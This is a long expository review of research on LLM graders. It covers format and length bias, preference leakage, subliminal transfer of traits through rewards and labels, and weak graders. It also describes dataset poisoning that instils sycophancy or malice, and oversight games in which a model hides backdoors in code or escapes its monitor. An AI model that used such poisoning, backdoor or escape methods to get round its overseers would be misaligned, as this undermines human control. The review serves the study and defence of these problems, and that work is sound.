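Newer graders still have strong preferences about format. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), five models compared formatted and plain-prose answers with the same content. The style bias, which is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for plain prose, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.10 for the older GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while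 four of the five models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

The same models differed on length. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter version. A student's style may therefore depend on which strong grader its developer chooses.

### Changing a small model's style with a calibrated grader

A grader's rankings changed a small student's style, with an unintended side effect, in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, November 2026). Qian wanted a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights to write Chinese essays that sounded less like AI. Typical signs of AI writing included stock phrases such as "not only … but even more", formal connectives and repetition.

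Four attempts failed before one worked. Mixing phonetic spellings into the training text made the model repeat itself more. When given a plan for pauses and sentence lengths, the model mostly didn't follow it. A reward for human-like speech rhythm, measured on a synthetic reading of the text, raised the rhythm score, but a human rater picked the supposedly better text in only 8 of 16 pairs, and an LLM grader in 9 of 16. A reward based on 18 countable features of style did little better. In a blind test, high-scoring texts beat low-scoring ones 62.5% of the time (confidence interval 39% to 84%).

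Qian then used the grader's preferences directly. The grader, GLM-5.3-Flash, first had to pass a test of 16 pairs with known answers, and got them all right. It then compared each pair of the student's own essays twice, once in each order, and Qian kept only consistent verdicts. After DPO on 89 pairs, the student's new essays were compared with the original model's on 24 pairs from eight unseen prompts. The new essays won 18, lost 2 and tied 4, a score of 0.833 counting ties as half a win. Repetition disappeared, and accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed.

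Training on a larger set of 240 pairs shrank the median essay to 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300. The grader had preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the consistent pairs, and the student had learned to be brief. Training on pairs that differed in length by at most 30 characters still produced shorter essays, probably because a conversational style tends to be briefer.

Qian repaired most of the damage by adding a term to the training objective that raises the probability of the preferred essay, and not only its lead over the rejected one. A large weight on this term removed the improvement in style, but with a smaller weight the student kept its new style and scored 0.771 against the original model. The paper gives two different median lengths for these essays, 213 and 156 characters, so it isn't clear how complete the repair was.

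The student wrote every essay it trained on, so its new habits can only have come from the grader's choices. It is less certain whether readers would like the result, because the same grader supplied the training preferences and judged the test, which was small (24 pairs on eight prompts).

### Preference leakage

Style from a teacher's texts can also distort a later evaluation. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of both Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each teacher's answers. Neither model had earlier chatbot training, which might have given it another model's style. The three teachers then graded the students in pairwise comparisons on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

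Let WR(i,j) be the win rate that grader j gives to the student of teacher i. The preference leakage score for teachers i and j is

½ × [(WR(i,i) − AVG(i,j)) / AVG(i,j) + (WR(j,j) − AVG(j,i)) / AVG(j,i)],

where AVG(i,j) is the mean of WR(i,i) and WR(i,j). Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o grades and 40% of the time when Gemini grades. The mean is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure exceeds it by a fifth. Gemini exceeds the mean for its own student by the same proportion, so the score is 20%.

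For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 28.7% on Arena-Hard and 18.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an average of 23.6%. The students of Llama and Gemini averaged 16.4%, and those of GPT-4o and Llama averaged −0.1%. A score near zero means only that the two graders roughly agreed on each student's win rate, which could happen if both were fair or if they shared a bias.

Li and colleagues then varied how the graders were related to the model that wrote the training data. These tests used only Mistral-7B students and the GPT and Gemini families. Each benchmark figure is an average over the two graders, and the last column is the average of the two benchmarks.

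| Source of the training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader itself | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| A student of the grader, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| A student of the grader, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| A model from the grader's series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the family | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

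In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on the grader's texts wrote the training data for a new student. The bias was almost as large as when the grader wrote the data, so it can pass through an intermediate model that a developer may not think to check. The last two rows are harder to interpret. The same-series graders were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the other-series graders were the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The drop from 8.9% to 2.8% could therefore reflect the graders' ability as well as their relation to the data.

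Much less of the bias passed to the student through rankings than through texts. When the graders supplied DPO preferences to a student already trained on human-written answers, the average score was 5.2%. That was after a single round of training, though, and Zhang and colleagues found that repeated rounds strengthen a format bias.

The smallest student in each of three model families showed the most preference leakage. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn surface features that recur throughout the data, such as format. If they are right, leakage is worst where the gap between teacher and student is largest. They did not test this explanation directly.

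The graders did not seem to recognise their own students' texts, since their accuracy was close to guessing. A small trained classifier could tell the three groups of students apart 82% of the time, so the texts contained recognisable traces of the teachers. Asking graders to disregard a familiar style may not help if they can't identify it.

The leakage score compares graders with one another, so it can't show which of them is closer to human judgment. Another test by Li and colleagues used pairs of answers that people had already judged, with one answer in each pair coming from a model trained on GPT-family outputs. GPT-4 wrongly favoured that model 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured the other one. Telling GPT-4 about the problem didn't help. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of labelled examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

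### Evidence against a general taste for familiar text

One explanation for preference leakage is that training teaches a model both to write predictable text and to prefer it when grading. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) with two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Each version wrote about 200 very short stories, then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

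The writing did become more predictable. The researchers used the untrained base model of the other family to measure how surprising each word was. Stories from the trained versions of OLMo-2 were 7% to 9% less surprising than those from its base version. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%.

The graders' preference for predictable stories hardly changed with training. When asked which story was better, no trained version favored the more predictable one by even one percentage point more than before, according to the best estimates. These come from only ten prompts, so growth of up to about 5 points is possible for the pairs that differed most. Other habits changed more, and some trained versions became more influenced by length or by the order of the stories. When asked which story was more creative, one Zephyr version chose a story's words in scrambled order over the story itself 87% of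 the time.

These results are evidence against a general bias toward predictable text among graders, but they don't contradict the leakage experiments. No grader judged stories from its own family or from a model it had taught, and the graders were small, with 7 billion weights each. The upper limit of 5 points also doesn't rule out a modest bias. A leakage score of 8.9%, the figure for models in the same series, corresponds to win rates of about 54.5% and 45.5% if both graders are equally biased.

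DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct challenge in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They trained two 8B models on texts by Claude Sonnet 5 to coach dental hygiene students, and had five newer models score the results. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude's texts, its scores should have risen relative to those of GPT-6.1 Sol as the training data grew from 1,000 to 3,800 examples. None of the seven measures showed this for both 8B models. But even the smallest training set consisted entirely of Claude's texts, and a thousand examples may be enough to teach most of a style, so the test could have missed a bias already present at 1,000 examples.

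### Separating style from quality

The most direct test is to change the style and keep the content. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers to remove style, format or wording before grading. For the students of GPT and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when style was removed and to 9.8% when format was removed. For the students of Llama and Gemini, removing either one lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Visible style seems to explain up to half of the bias. The rest may come from content, style that the rewriting missed, or traits that leave no visible sign.

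A rewrite can change more than the researcher intends, so the test needs controls. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared seven LLM graders with eight models that return only a probability for each possible verdict. They added padding, false citations or an emotional tone to one of two answers, without changing which was better. They tried each change on both the better and the worse answer, because a bias against padding causes errors only when the better answer is padded. They also sent every original prompt twice. If a grader changes 12% of its verdicts after a rewrite but 4% when given the same prompt again, the rewrite accounts for about 8 percentage points.

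Style can have a very large effect on grading. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical probability-only model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. LLM graders from 2026 were less biased overall. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) applies a similar method to research proposals, presenting the same idea in several styles.

Developers can also add a grader from an unrelated family that supplied none of the student's training data. If the student's lead disappears with the new grader, preference leakage is a likely reason. If the lead remains, a shared bias is still possible, since models from Google, Anthropic and Meta all favoured formatted text in Soumik's tests. It helps to measure each grader's preferences first. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that one of its four graders had no bias towards long answers. A simple comparison with human verdicts could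 miss this difference.

Length should be checked separately. Qian's first successful student scored 0.833 on all 24 test pairs but 0.765 on the 16 in which the essays differed by at most 100 characters, so brevity may have contributed to its success. But matching lengths can go too far, because a longer answer is sometimes more complete, so Soumik used both padded answers and answers cut short. All five graders chose the complete answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time, including those that also favored padded answers.

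Tasks with checkable answers don't depend on the grader's taste. In Tan and colleagues' pretraining experiments, students improved far less on standard tests than in the grader's comparisons. But even a checkable task can reward format if the program that marks it expects the answer in a particular place. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) therefore marks each answer twice, once strictly and once ignoring format. If strict accuracy rises from 40% to 60% while lenient accuracy rises only from 58% to 61%, the student has mostly learned where to put its answer. In the paper's experiments, the main gain from a short period of reinforcement learning came from learning this.

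## How hidden traits travel through scores and preference labels

A student can pick up traits that are easy to count, such as lists and em dashes, but it can also pick up traits from data that show no sign of them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* recounts the best-known case, in which they told GPT-4.1 to write number sequences and fill them with a love of owls. A second copy of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the numbers, then preferred owls too.

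In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. They instructed the teacher to love one animal, had it continue lists such as "192, 437, 362", and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. The student started from the same model and was not given the instruction. After training on 25,800 answers from a cat-loving teacher, one student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while another, trained on the same numbers by a different method, did so only 3% of the time.

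The instruction slightly changes the probability of each number, and the student has only those changes to learn from. Researchers still disagree about how training on the numbers gives the student the teacher's preference for the animal, but the preference transfers most strongly when teacher and student start from the same model.

A grader can pass much less information to a student than a teacher can. The student trains on its own answers, and the grader adds only a score or a choice between two of them. If the student still picks up a trait from the grader, checking the training texts for that trait won't help, because the grader wrote none of them.

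### A preference hidden in labels

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The student, which had no special instruction, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The grader then scored each continuation c of a prompt x:

Δs = log p(c | x, "You love cats…") − log p(c | x, neutral instruction).

The score is positive when the instruction to love cats makes the continuation more probable. For example, if the log-probability is −40.2 with the instruction and −40.5 without it, Δs is +0.3. The continuation with the highest score became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest score became the rejected answer.

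The researchers trained one student on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. A control student trained on pairs chosen without the cat instruction. All three then answered 50 versions of a multiple-choice question asking which of five animals was their favourite. The table shows the change in preference for the target animal, apparently in percentage points of probability.

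| Target | Normal labels vs control | Swapped labels vs control | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

The labels clearly changed the student's preference for cats and lions, and swapping them reversed the effect. They had almost no effect for pandas, which the student with normal labels favoured more than the student with swapped labels on only 52% of the questions. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the grader's initial preference for each animal matters, but they didn't test this.

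Repeating the process did not reliably strengthen the trait. When the students wrote new answers for a second round of DPO, the total difference fell for all three animals, to 8.2, 9.6 and 0.2. A second round of plain fine-tuning on the preferred or rejected answers increased the difference, but it started much lower. For cats, for example, it rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

The scoring method also makes transfer easier than it would be in practice. Subtracting the neutral log-probability removes nearly everything else that affects the grader's judgment, and ordinary graders don't do this. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked the grader which of two continuations it preferred, the results were erratic. With a grader biased only by its instruction, the student with normal labels showed the stronger preference on 0% of the cat questions, 12% of the lion questions and 34% of the panda questions,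 so the labels mostly had the opposite of the intended effect. With a grader that had also been fine-tuned on the trait, the figures were higher for lions (84%) and pandas (62%), but only 2% for cats.

### A preference hidden in rewards

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, left out the subtraction and used the grader's full score as the reward in GRPO. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47. The grader was a copy of the student's starting model, given a favourite animal through either an instruction ("You love elephants") or fine-tuning. It scored each list by its log-probability.

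A student's preferences also drift during training for reasons unrelated to the grader's animal. Kim and Choi therefore ran the training in pairs, with the same starting weights and prompts but two graders that preferred different animals, such as elephants and tigers. They measured each student's preference margin B, the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 unfinished answers to questions about preferences. Transfer is half the difference between the two students' changes in B:

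S = ½ × (ΔB with the elephant grader − ΔB with the tiger grader).

Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of biasing the grader, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, which gave 48 combinations. They dropped two because the student wrote too few valid lists, and ran 8 to 28 pairs of students for each of the others. They statistically established transfer in 18 combinations, always towards the grader's animal. Seventeen of these passed at a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning that about 5% of such findings should be false alarms, and the other narrowly missed. Six of the 18 used lists of numbers, which can't contain any letter of an animal's name.

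One combination had a visible leak. Early in training, 13% to 18% of Qwen's lists for the animals warbler and slug contained words such as "squishy" and "slithery", and the slug-loving grader rewarded them. The other 17 results held when Kim and Choi excluded that combination.

They also tested whether the difference between the graders caused the transfer. In two combinations, they scored every list with both graders and trained each student on the average, which removed the difference but kept everything the graders had in common. The students changed about as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared. In one combination, S went from +0.089 to +0.004. The part of the reward that carried the trait made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance.

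### What one training step does

When GRPO makes an answer more or less probable, the student's other behaviour also changes slightly, because the same weights produce all of it. Let k(c) be the effect on B of making answer c more probable. To a first approximation, one training step changes B by

ΔB ≈ η × Σ A(c) × k(c),

where A(c) is the advantage of the answer and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

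Suppose a student writes four lists that never mention an animal, with k values of 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. The elephant grader ranks them in that order, which gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 if the scores are evenly spaced. Multiplying each advantage by its k value and adding the results gives 0.27 − 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.27, or about 0.45. The tiger grader swaps the top two lists, and its sum is about 0.18. Both students move towards elephants, but the one trained by the elephant grader moves further. Half the difference between the two sums, about 0.13, is the transfer from this step.

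In the real experiments, too, both students in a pair usually moved in the same direction but by different amounts. A developer who trained only one student would see it move but couldn't tell how much of the movement came from the grader's animal.

The difference between the two graders can be written as d(c), half the difference between the advantages they give to answer c. For N answers,

transfer in the first step ≈ η × N × corr(d, k) × σ_d × σ_k,

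where σ is a standard deviation. A trait therefore moves only if the graders disagree about some answers, and if the answers that the elephant grader favours are ones that push the student towards elephants. This formula describes the start of training well but not the later steps, because k changes along with the student.

### From the grader's scores to the student's answers

Kim and Choi divide the transmission of a trait into four stages, and transmission can fail at any of them. The first stage, emission, is the trace that the trait leaves in the grader's scores. To measure it, they compared how much scores differ between graders with different animals to how much they differ between graders with the same animal but a different instruction or fine-tuning run. Scores differed more between animals than within one animal in 45 of 46 combinations. The gap was about 40% for invented words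 and about 10% for numbers.

The traces had little to do with animals as such. Graders favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. Among numbers, they favoured larger or smaller ones depending on which animal the instruction named, regardless of its real size. Replacing "love" with "hate" in the instruction left these number preferences largely intact, so merely mentioning the animal produced much of the effect. The attitude still mattered in training, where transfer was established in five of six combinations with "love", three with "hate" and two with a neutral mention.

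Absorption, corr(d, k), measures how closely what the graders disagree about matches what moves the student. Across 35 combinations, absorption averaged over eight versions of each grader correlated with the final transfer at 0.49. Some graders had a clear trace of the trait but favoured lists that pushed the student the wrong way.

Transfer, the third stage, builds up over the 80 training steps. The match can appear or reverse during training because the student keeps writing different lists. More training doesn't always increase transfer. When Kim and Choi extended one combination to 160 steps at a constant learning rate, S peaked at +0.100 near step 48 and fell to +0.018 by the end.

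The last stage is behaviour, meaning whether the student answers differently. The measured shifts were small, with S averaging 0.035 across the 18 established combinations. The odds of one animal's name over the other therefore differed between the two students by a factor of e^0.07, or about 1.07. If one student were equally likely to say either name, the other would choose the grader's animal about 51.7% of the time.

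Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 combinations and found a change towards the grader's animal in two. The share of answers naming that animal differed between the paired students by about 0.9 percentage points in one and 1.7 in the other. Neither difference was significant after correction for 12 tests, and one came from a combination without established transfer. Whether answers changed depended largely on which form of the animal's name the transfer affected. One combination had three times as much transfer as another, but its students' answers didn't change, because the transfer didn't affect the capitalized singular that a direct answer uses.

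A preference for warblers is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with graders instructed to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, each paired with a grader instructed to love the opposite. Students again wrote only invented words or numbers. At the end of training, Kim and Choi established transfer in 6 of 12 combinations, but in two of those six it went against the grader's trait. The strongest case was a Qwen student that came to describe itself as harsher. When students chose between two descriptions of themselves, their choices moved with the grader in three combinations, by at most one percentage point.

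### Graders larger than the student

In all these results, the grader was a copy of the student's starting model, so there was no capability gap. Kim and Choi then replaced it with other models, including 8B models from both families, about five to eight times the size of the students. The ranges in the table are averages for each student and each way of biasing the grader.

| Grader | Emission | Correlation with the own-model grader's trace | Established transfer |
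|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own model | 0.12 to 0.37 | – | 18 of 46 |
| Similar size, other family | 0.13 to 0.35 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0 of 46 |
| 8B, same family | 0.10 to 0.41 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 0 of 8 |
| 8B, other family | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0 of 8 |

The 8B graders' scores contained as much of a trace as before, but none of the 16 combinations detectably passed on the trait. The eight combinations chosen for this test had all shown transfer with the student's own model. On the same pairs of runs, the average S fell from +0.041 to −0.007 with the 8B grader from the student's family and to +0.012 with the one from the other family.

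An 8B grader with a preference for elephants favours lists that would push an 8B model towards elephants, but most of those lists would not push a 1B model the same way. The correlation between the two models' k values was only 0.12 within a family and 0.08 across families. Most of what the larger grader rewarded because of its preference therefore had no consistent effect on the small student's preference for elephants.

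This doesn't show that larger graders are safe. Each of the 16 combinations had only eight pairs of runs, and chance differences between runs were large. Even with the student's own model as the grader, fewer than half of the 18 established results would have been significant on their first eight pairs alone. The drop in the average suggests transfer was weaker, but a small effect could remain.

The students also wrote meaningless lists, which contain few cues that different models share. Some of the match survived where there was a shared cue. All the graders favoured invented words with letters from their animal's name, and for Qwen students writing such words, absorption predicted the small shifts caused by graders from the other family (r = 0.84 across ten combinations). Ordinary answers contain many more cues that different models treat in much the same way. A larger grader that favours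 rudeness could reward rude answers directly, which the rules of this experiment made impossible.

These experiments also differ from common practice because Kim and Choi used log-probabilities as scores, which makes the reward closer to that of on-policy distillation than to a written verdict. Replacing the scores with fixed ranks made no detectable difference in two combinations, so fine differences between scores are not essential. But a log-probability can rank eight almost identical lists, while a grader asked for marks out of ten might give them all the same mark. Magistrali and colleagues got erratic results from written choices, which suggests that ordinary verdicts carry less of a hidden trait, at least on numbers.

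### Preference pairs that work across models

Hidden traits can move between quite different models when someone selects the training data for that purpose. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, call their method logit-linear selection. It starts with an existing dataset of preferred and rejected answers and an instruction s that describes the trait. Each pair gets the score

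w = [log p(r⁺ | x, s) − log p(r⁺ | x)] − [log p(r⁻ | x, s) − log p(r⁻ | x)],

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers to prompt x. If the instruction raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 0.6 and that of the rejected answer by 0.2, w is 0.4. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains a student on them with DPO. In one experiment, the instruction was to respond in Spanish. The dataset contained no Spanish, yet the student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish.

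The explanation rests on an approximation that earlier work had tested on real models,

log p(r | x, s) ≈ ⟨ψ(x, r), φ(s)⟩,

in which one vector stands for the prompt and answer, another stands for the instruction, and their inner product gives the log-probability. Nearly every pair then leans slightly towards or away from any given trait, even when its text has nothing to do with it. Selection collects the pairs that lean the same way.

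Suppose each selected pair pushes the student 0.05 units towards the trait and also pushes it about 1 unit at random, either towards the trait or away from it. Over 100 pairs, the consistent pushes add up to 5 units, less than the typical random total of 10. Over 25,000 pairs, they add up to 1,250 units, against a random total of about 158. Reading the pairs one at a time would reveal very little, because the random push in each pair is about 20 times larger than the consistent one.

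In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) applied the method to traits that matter more for safety. They used OLMo-2-1B to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for malice towards humans. All five student models they trained showed more of the chosen trait than before training, and more than students trained on random pairs. Four of the five were unrelated to OLMo-2-1B.

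These pairs carry a trait between models when the 8B graders' scores did not, probably in part because real answers to varied questions have similar associations in different models, whereas random-looking numbers have few. Logit-linear selection also cancels the selecting model's general preferences and searches a huge pool for the most useful pairs, while a GRPO grader can only rank the eight answers it is given. The method is therefore better evidence about deliberate poisoning of a dataset than about an accidental bias in a grader. The selecting model in the experiment by Hu and colleagues was small, and several of its students were much larger, so the experiment does not test a strong grader with a weak student.

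Traits can also pass between models through ordinary text from a teacher. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transferring positive sentiment towards Catholicism, New York City and Stalin this way. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in this type of data, and people and LLMs could often identify them. Transfer between models may therefore depend on faint hints in the meaning of the text, in which case some of it would not be strictly subliminal.

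### Training choices that strengthen transfer

The 87% and 3% results in the cat experiment came from different ways of updating the student. The 3% student could change all its weights freely, while the 87% student used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices. The dimension these two matrices share, called the rank, was 1, the lowest possible.

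Feng and colleagues found that such restrictions, which developers use to save memory or to keep a student close to its original behaviour, helped unwanted traits transfer. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the transfer of animal preferences through numbers fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256. Penalising large weight changes led high-rank students to acquire the trait, which they had barely done without the penalty. Even students without any restriction acquired it strongly from 500,000 different examples, but repeating 10,000 examples 40 times worked much less well.

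Similarly, when preference labels were chosen by logit-linear selection, students with low-rank updates acquired the trait more strongly than students that could change all their weights, although the exact rank mattered less than it did with numbers. Raising DPO's β from 0.04 to 0.16, which holds the student closer to its starting point, also strengthened transfer on two datasets. Feng and colleagues suggest that learning a simple preference takes only a simple change to the model, and that restricting training favours such changes over memorizing individual examples.

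Hu and colleagues found other ways to bring out a trait. Two Llama 3 students had picked up almost none of a teacher's animal preference from the numbers it generated. They acquired the preference when the researchers either added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' instructions during training and testing, or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors. If no trait appears in a trial run, that is weak evidence that the data are harmless, because another developer may train on the same data differently. The same caution applies to the 8B graders, which Kim and Choi tested with only one training recipe.

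### Finding the trait before training

Hu and colleagues also developed a method, SALVE, for finding a hidden trait in a dataset without knowing what to look for. If a teacher wrote the data under a secret instruction, no other instruction should predict the data better. The expected loss under a candidate instruction s is

loss(s) = constant + KL(data under the secret instruction ‖ model under s),

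and the KL term is zero when s is the secret instruction. Finding the trait then becomes a search for the instruction that makes the data most probable.

SALVE can't try every possible text, so it starts with 128 adjustable vectors in place of an instruction and tunes them until the model predicts the data well. It then asks the same model to repeat its instructions in words. Because the reply is often generic, SALVE builds the description sentence by sentence, testing 64 candidates in each round and keeping the four that predict the data best.

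SALVE produced an instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teachers biased toward one of four animals. Hu and colleagues also tried eight other methods for optimizing prompts, counting variants. Seven never named the animal, and the eighth, on which SALVE builds, did so in 7 of 20 runs. SALVE also identified the animal from data that had not changed the student, which suggests that the trait was present in the data but the student had not learned it. SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its internal activations rather than by giving it an instruction.

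For preference data, SALVE searches for the instruction that gives the lowest DPO loss. Hu and colleagues ran it three times for each of the five students on the pairs selected for sycophancy or malice. An LLM then read each recovered instruction and predicted how the student would change. For almost every student, at least one run produced an instruction that usually let the LLM predict the trait, while random pairs almost always produced generic instructions. But individual runs could fail badly, and one on the sycophancy data returned only a friendly offer to recommend a film. A developer would therefore need several runs, ideally with more than one model.

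SALVE needs a fixed dataset, but in GRPO the student writes new answers at every step. Kim and Choi propose checking the grader instead. Before training, a developer would have the student write a sample of answers, score them twice with the grader, once with an instruction for a trait and once with an instruction for its opposite, and then calculate emission and absorption. Unlike SALVE, this check requires a list of traits to test for.

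The check gives a rough warning at best. Of the twelve combinations tested for rudeness, harshness and persuasiveness, the three with the weakest match to the student showed no transfer. The other nine began to move in the predicted direction, though two later reversed. But when Kim and Choi used absorption to predict which of the 46 animal combinations would have established transfer, they were right 57% of the time, compared with 61% if they had predicted no transfer in every case.

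## How accuracy falls when the grader is the weaker model

When the grader is less capable than the model it grades, it still accepts most correct answers, but Zhou and colleagues found that it misses far more of the wrong ones. Developers may not notice this, because they usually test a grader on answers they can already check, and many of those come from weaker models.

A grader's accuracy on a weak model's answers is poor evidence of its accuracy on a strong model's, because the two models make different errors. Suppose a grader catches 90% of wrong answers that contain a visible slip, such as a contradiction, and 10% of those that don't. If 75% of a weak model's errors contain a visible slip, the grader rejects 70% of that model's errors. If only 10% of a strong model's errors contain one, the grader rejects 18% of them. Testing the grader on more of the weak model's errors would make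 the 70% estimate more precise but would not reveal this drop.

Measuring how much accuracy falls when the grader is weaker requires trusted labels for the strong model's own answers. A grader no more accurate than the model can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

### Graders trained on older models' answers

Many developers fine-tune a small model as a grader because it costs less to run than a frontier model. The grader is trained on answers from the models available at the time, but stronger models soon replace them. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such a grader judges the newer models' answers.

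The researchers sorted nine open models into two groups. The weak group solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition math problems, and the strong group, whose models were mostly newer, solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair had a right and a wrong answer by the same model. A grader got credit only if it picked the right answer when the pair was shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Both groups were tested on the same questions, so harder questions cannot explain any difference.

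Three small models then learned to grade by training on GPT-4o's written judgments of pairs from one group. The table shows their accuracy on new questions after ordinary fine-tuning combined with DPO.

| Grader | Trained on answers from | Accuracy on weak models' answers | Accuracy on strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weak models | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Strong models | 57.6% | 59.3% |
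| Ministral 8B | Weak models | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 8B | Strong models | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Weak models | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Strong models | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The two 8B graders belong to the weak group, so they are the weaker model when they grade strong models' answers. Under all three training methods, every grader trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, with drops of 0.9 to 6.2 points across the nine combinations. Graders trained on strong models' answers lost little on weak models' answers, scoring between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the graders trained on weak ones.

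Accuracy falls partly because strong models' errors are harder to spot. Before any training, the three graders in the table were already 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on strong models' answers than on weak models' answers. After training on strong models' answers, all three did better on strong models than on weak ones. Graders can therefore learn what a stronger model's errors look like if someone can label them. Singh and colleagues had an answer key, and GPT-4o to write the explanations, but overseers of a model more capable than any other may have neither.

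Updating an old grader worked less well than training a new one. Singh and colleagues took graders trained with DPO on weak models' answers and trained them for one more pass on strong models' answers. Accuracy on strong models rose by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points for graders trained on strong models' answers from the start. Singh and colleagues conclude that the advantage of training a new grader largely disappears, but their accuracy figures contradict this.

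New questions often lowered accuracy more than new models did. Mistral Small 24B, trained on strong models' answers, judged 81% of pairs correctly when it had seen the question in training and 71% when it had not. On a second set of questions, which tested knowledge in 14 subjects, moving from weak to strong models lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points.

### Oversight as a game

The models in that study made honest mistakes, but an overseer may also face a model that tries to deceive it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies this case with two-player games in which a "Houdini" tries to escape oversight and a "Guard", usually the weaker model, tries to stop it.

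First, many models play each other in both roles, which gives a win rate for every pair. The researchers then convert the win rates into two Elo ratings per model, one for its skill as a Guard and one for its skill as a Houdini. Finally, they plot these game ratings against the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they use as its general Elo.

They expected each game rating E to depend on general Elo g as follows:

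- E = E₁ if g is at most g₁,
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂,
- E = E₂ if g is at least g₂.

Below g₁, a model can't really play the game, so a small improvement in general ability makes no difference. Above g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows. Between g₁ and g₂, the slope α measures how much general ability helps. With a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 100 points of general Elo gains 50 points of Elo in the game.

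Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1 can always go on to reach 6, 11, 16 and 21, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can bring the sum of the two moves to 5. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the expected curve, levelling off at the top once models had found the winning strategy, though some of the weaker models deviated from the curve.

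The four oversight games were more complex:

- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. The Guard is a judge who has to pick the right answer without access to the source text.
- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers (the Guards) try to work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a working program, and the Guard reviews the program.
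- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the AI got out.

The table shows how the ratings changed with general Elo. It also gives the Guard's estimated chance of success against a Houdini that is 400 general Elo points ahead. The Debate results are for questions from TruthfulQA.

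| Game | Houdini's rating as general Elo rises | Guard's rating as general Elo rises | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises | Rises more slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

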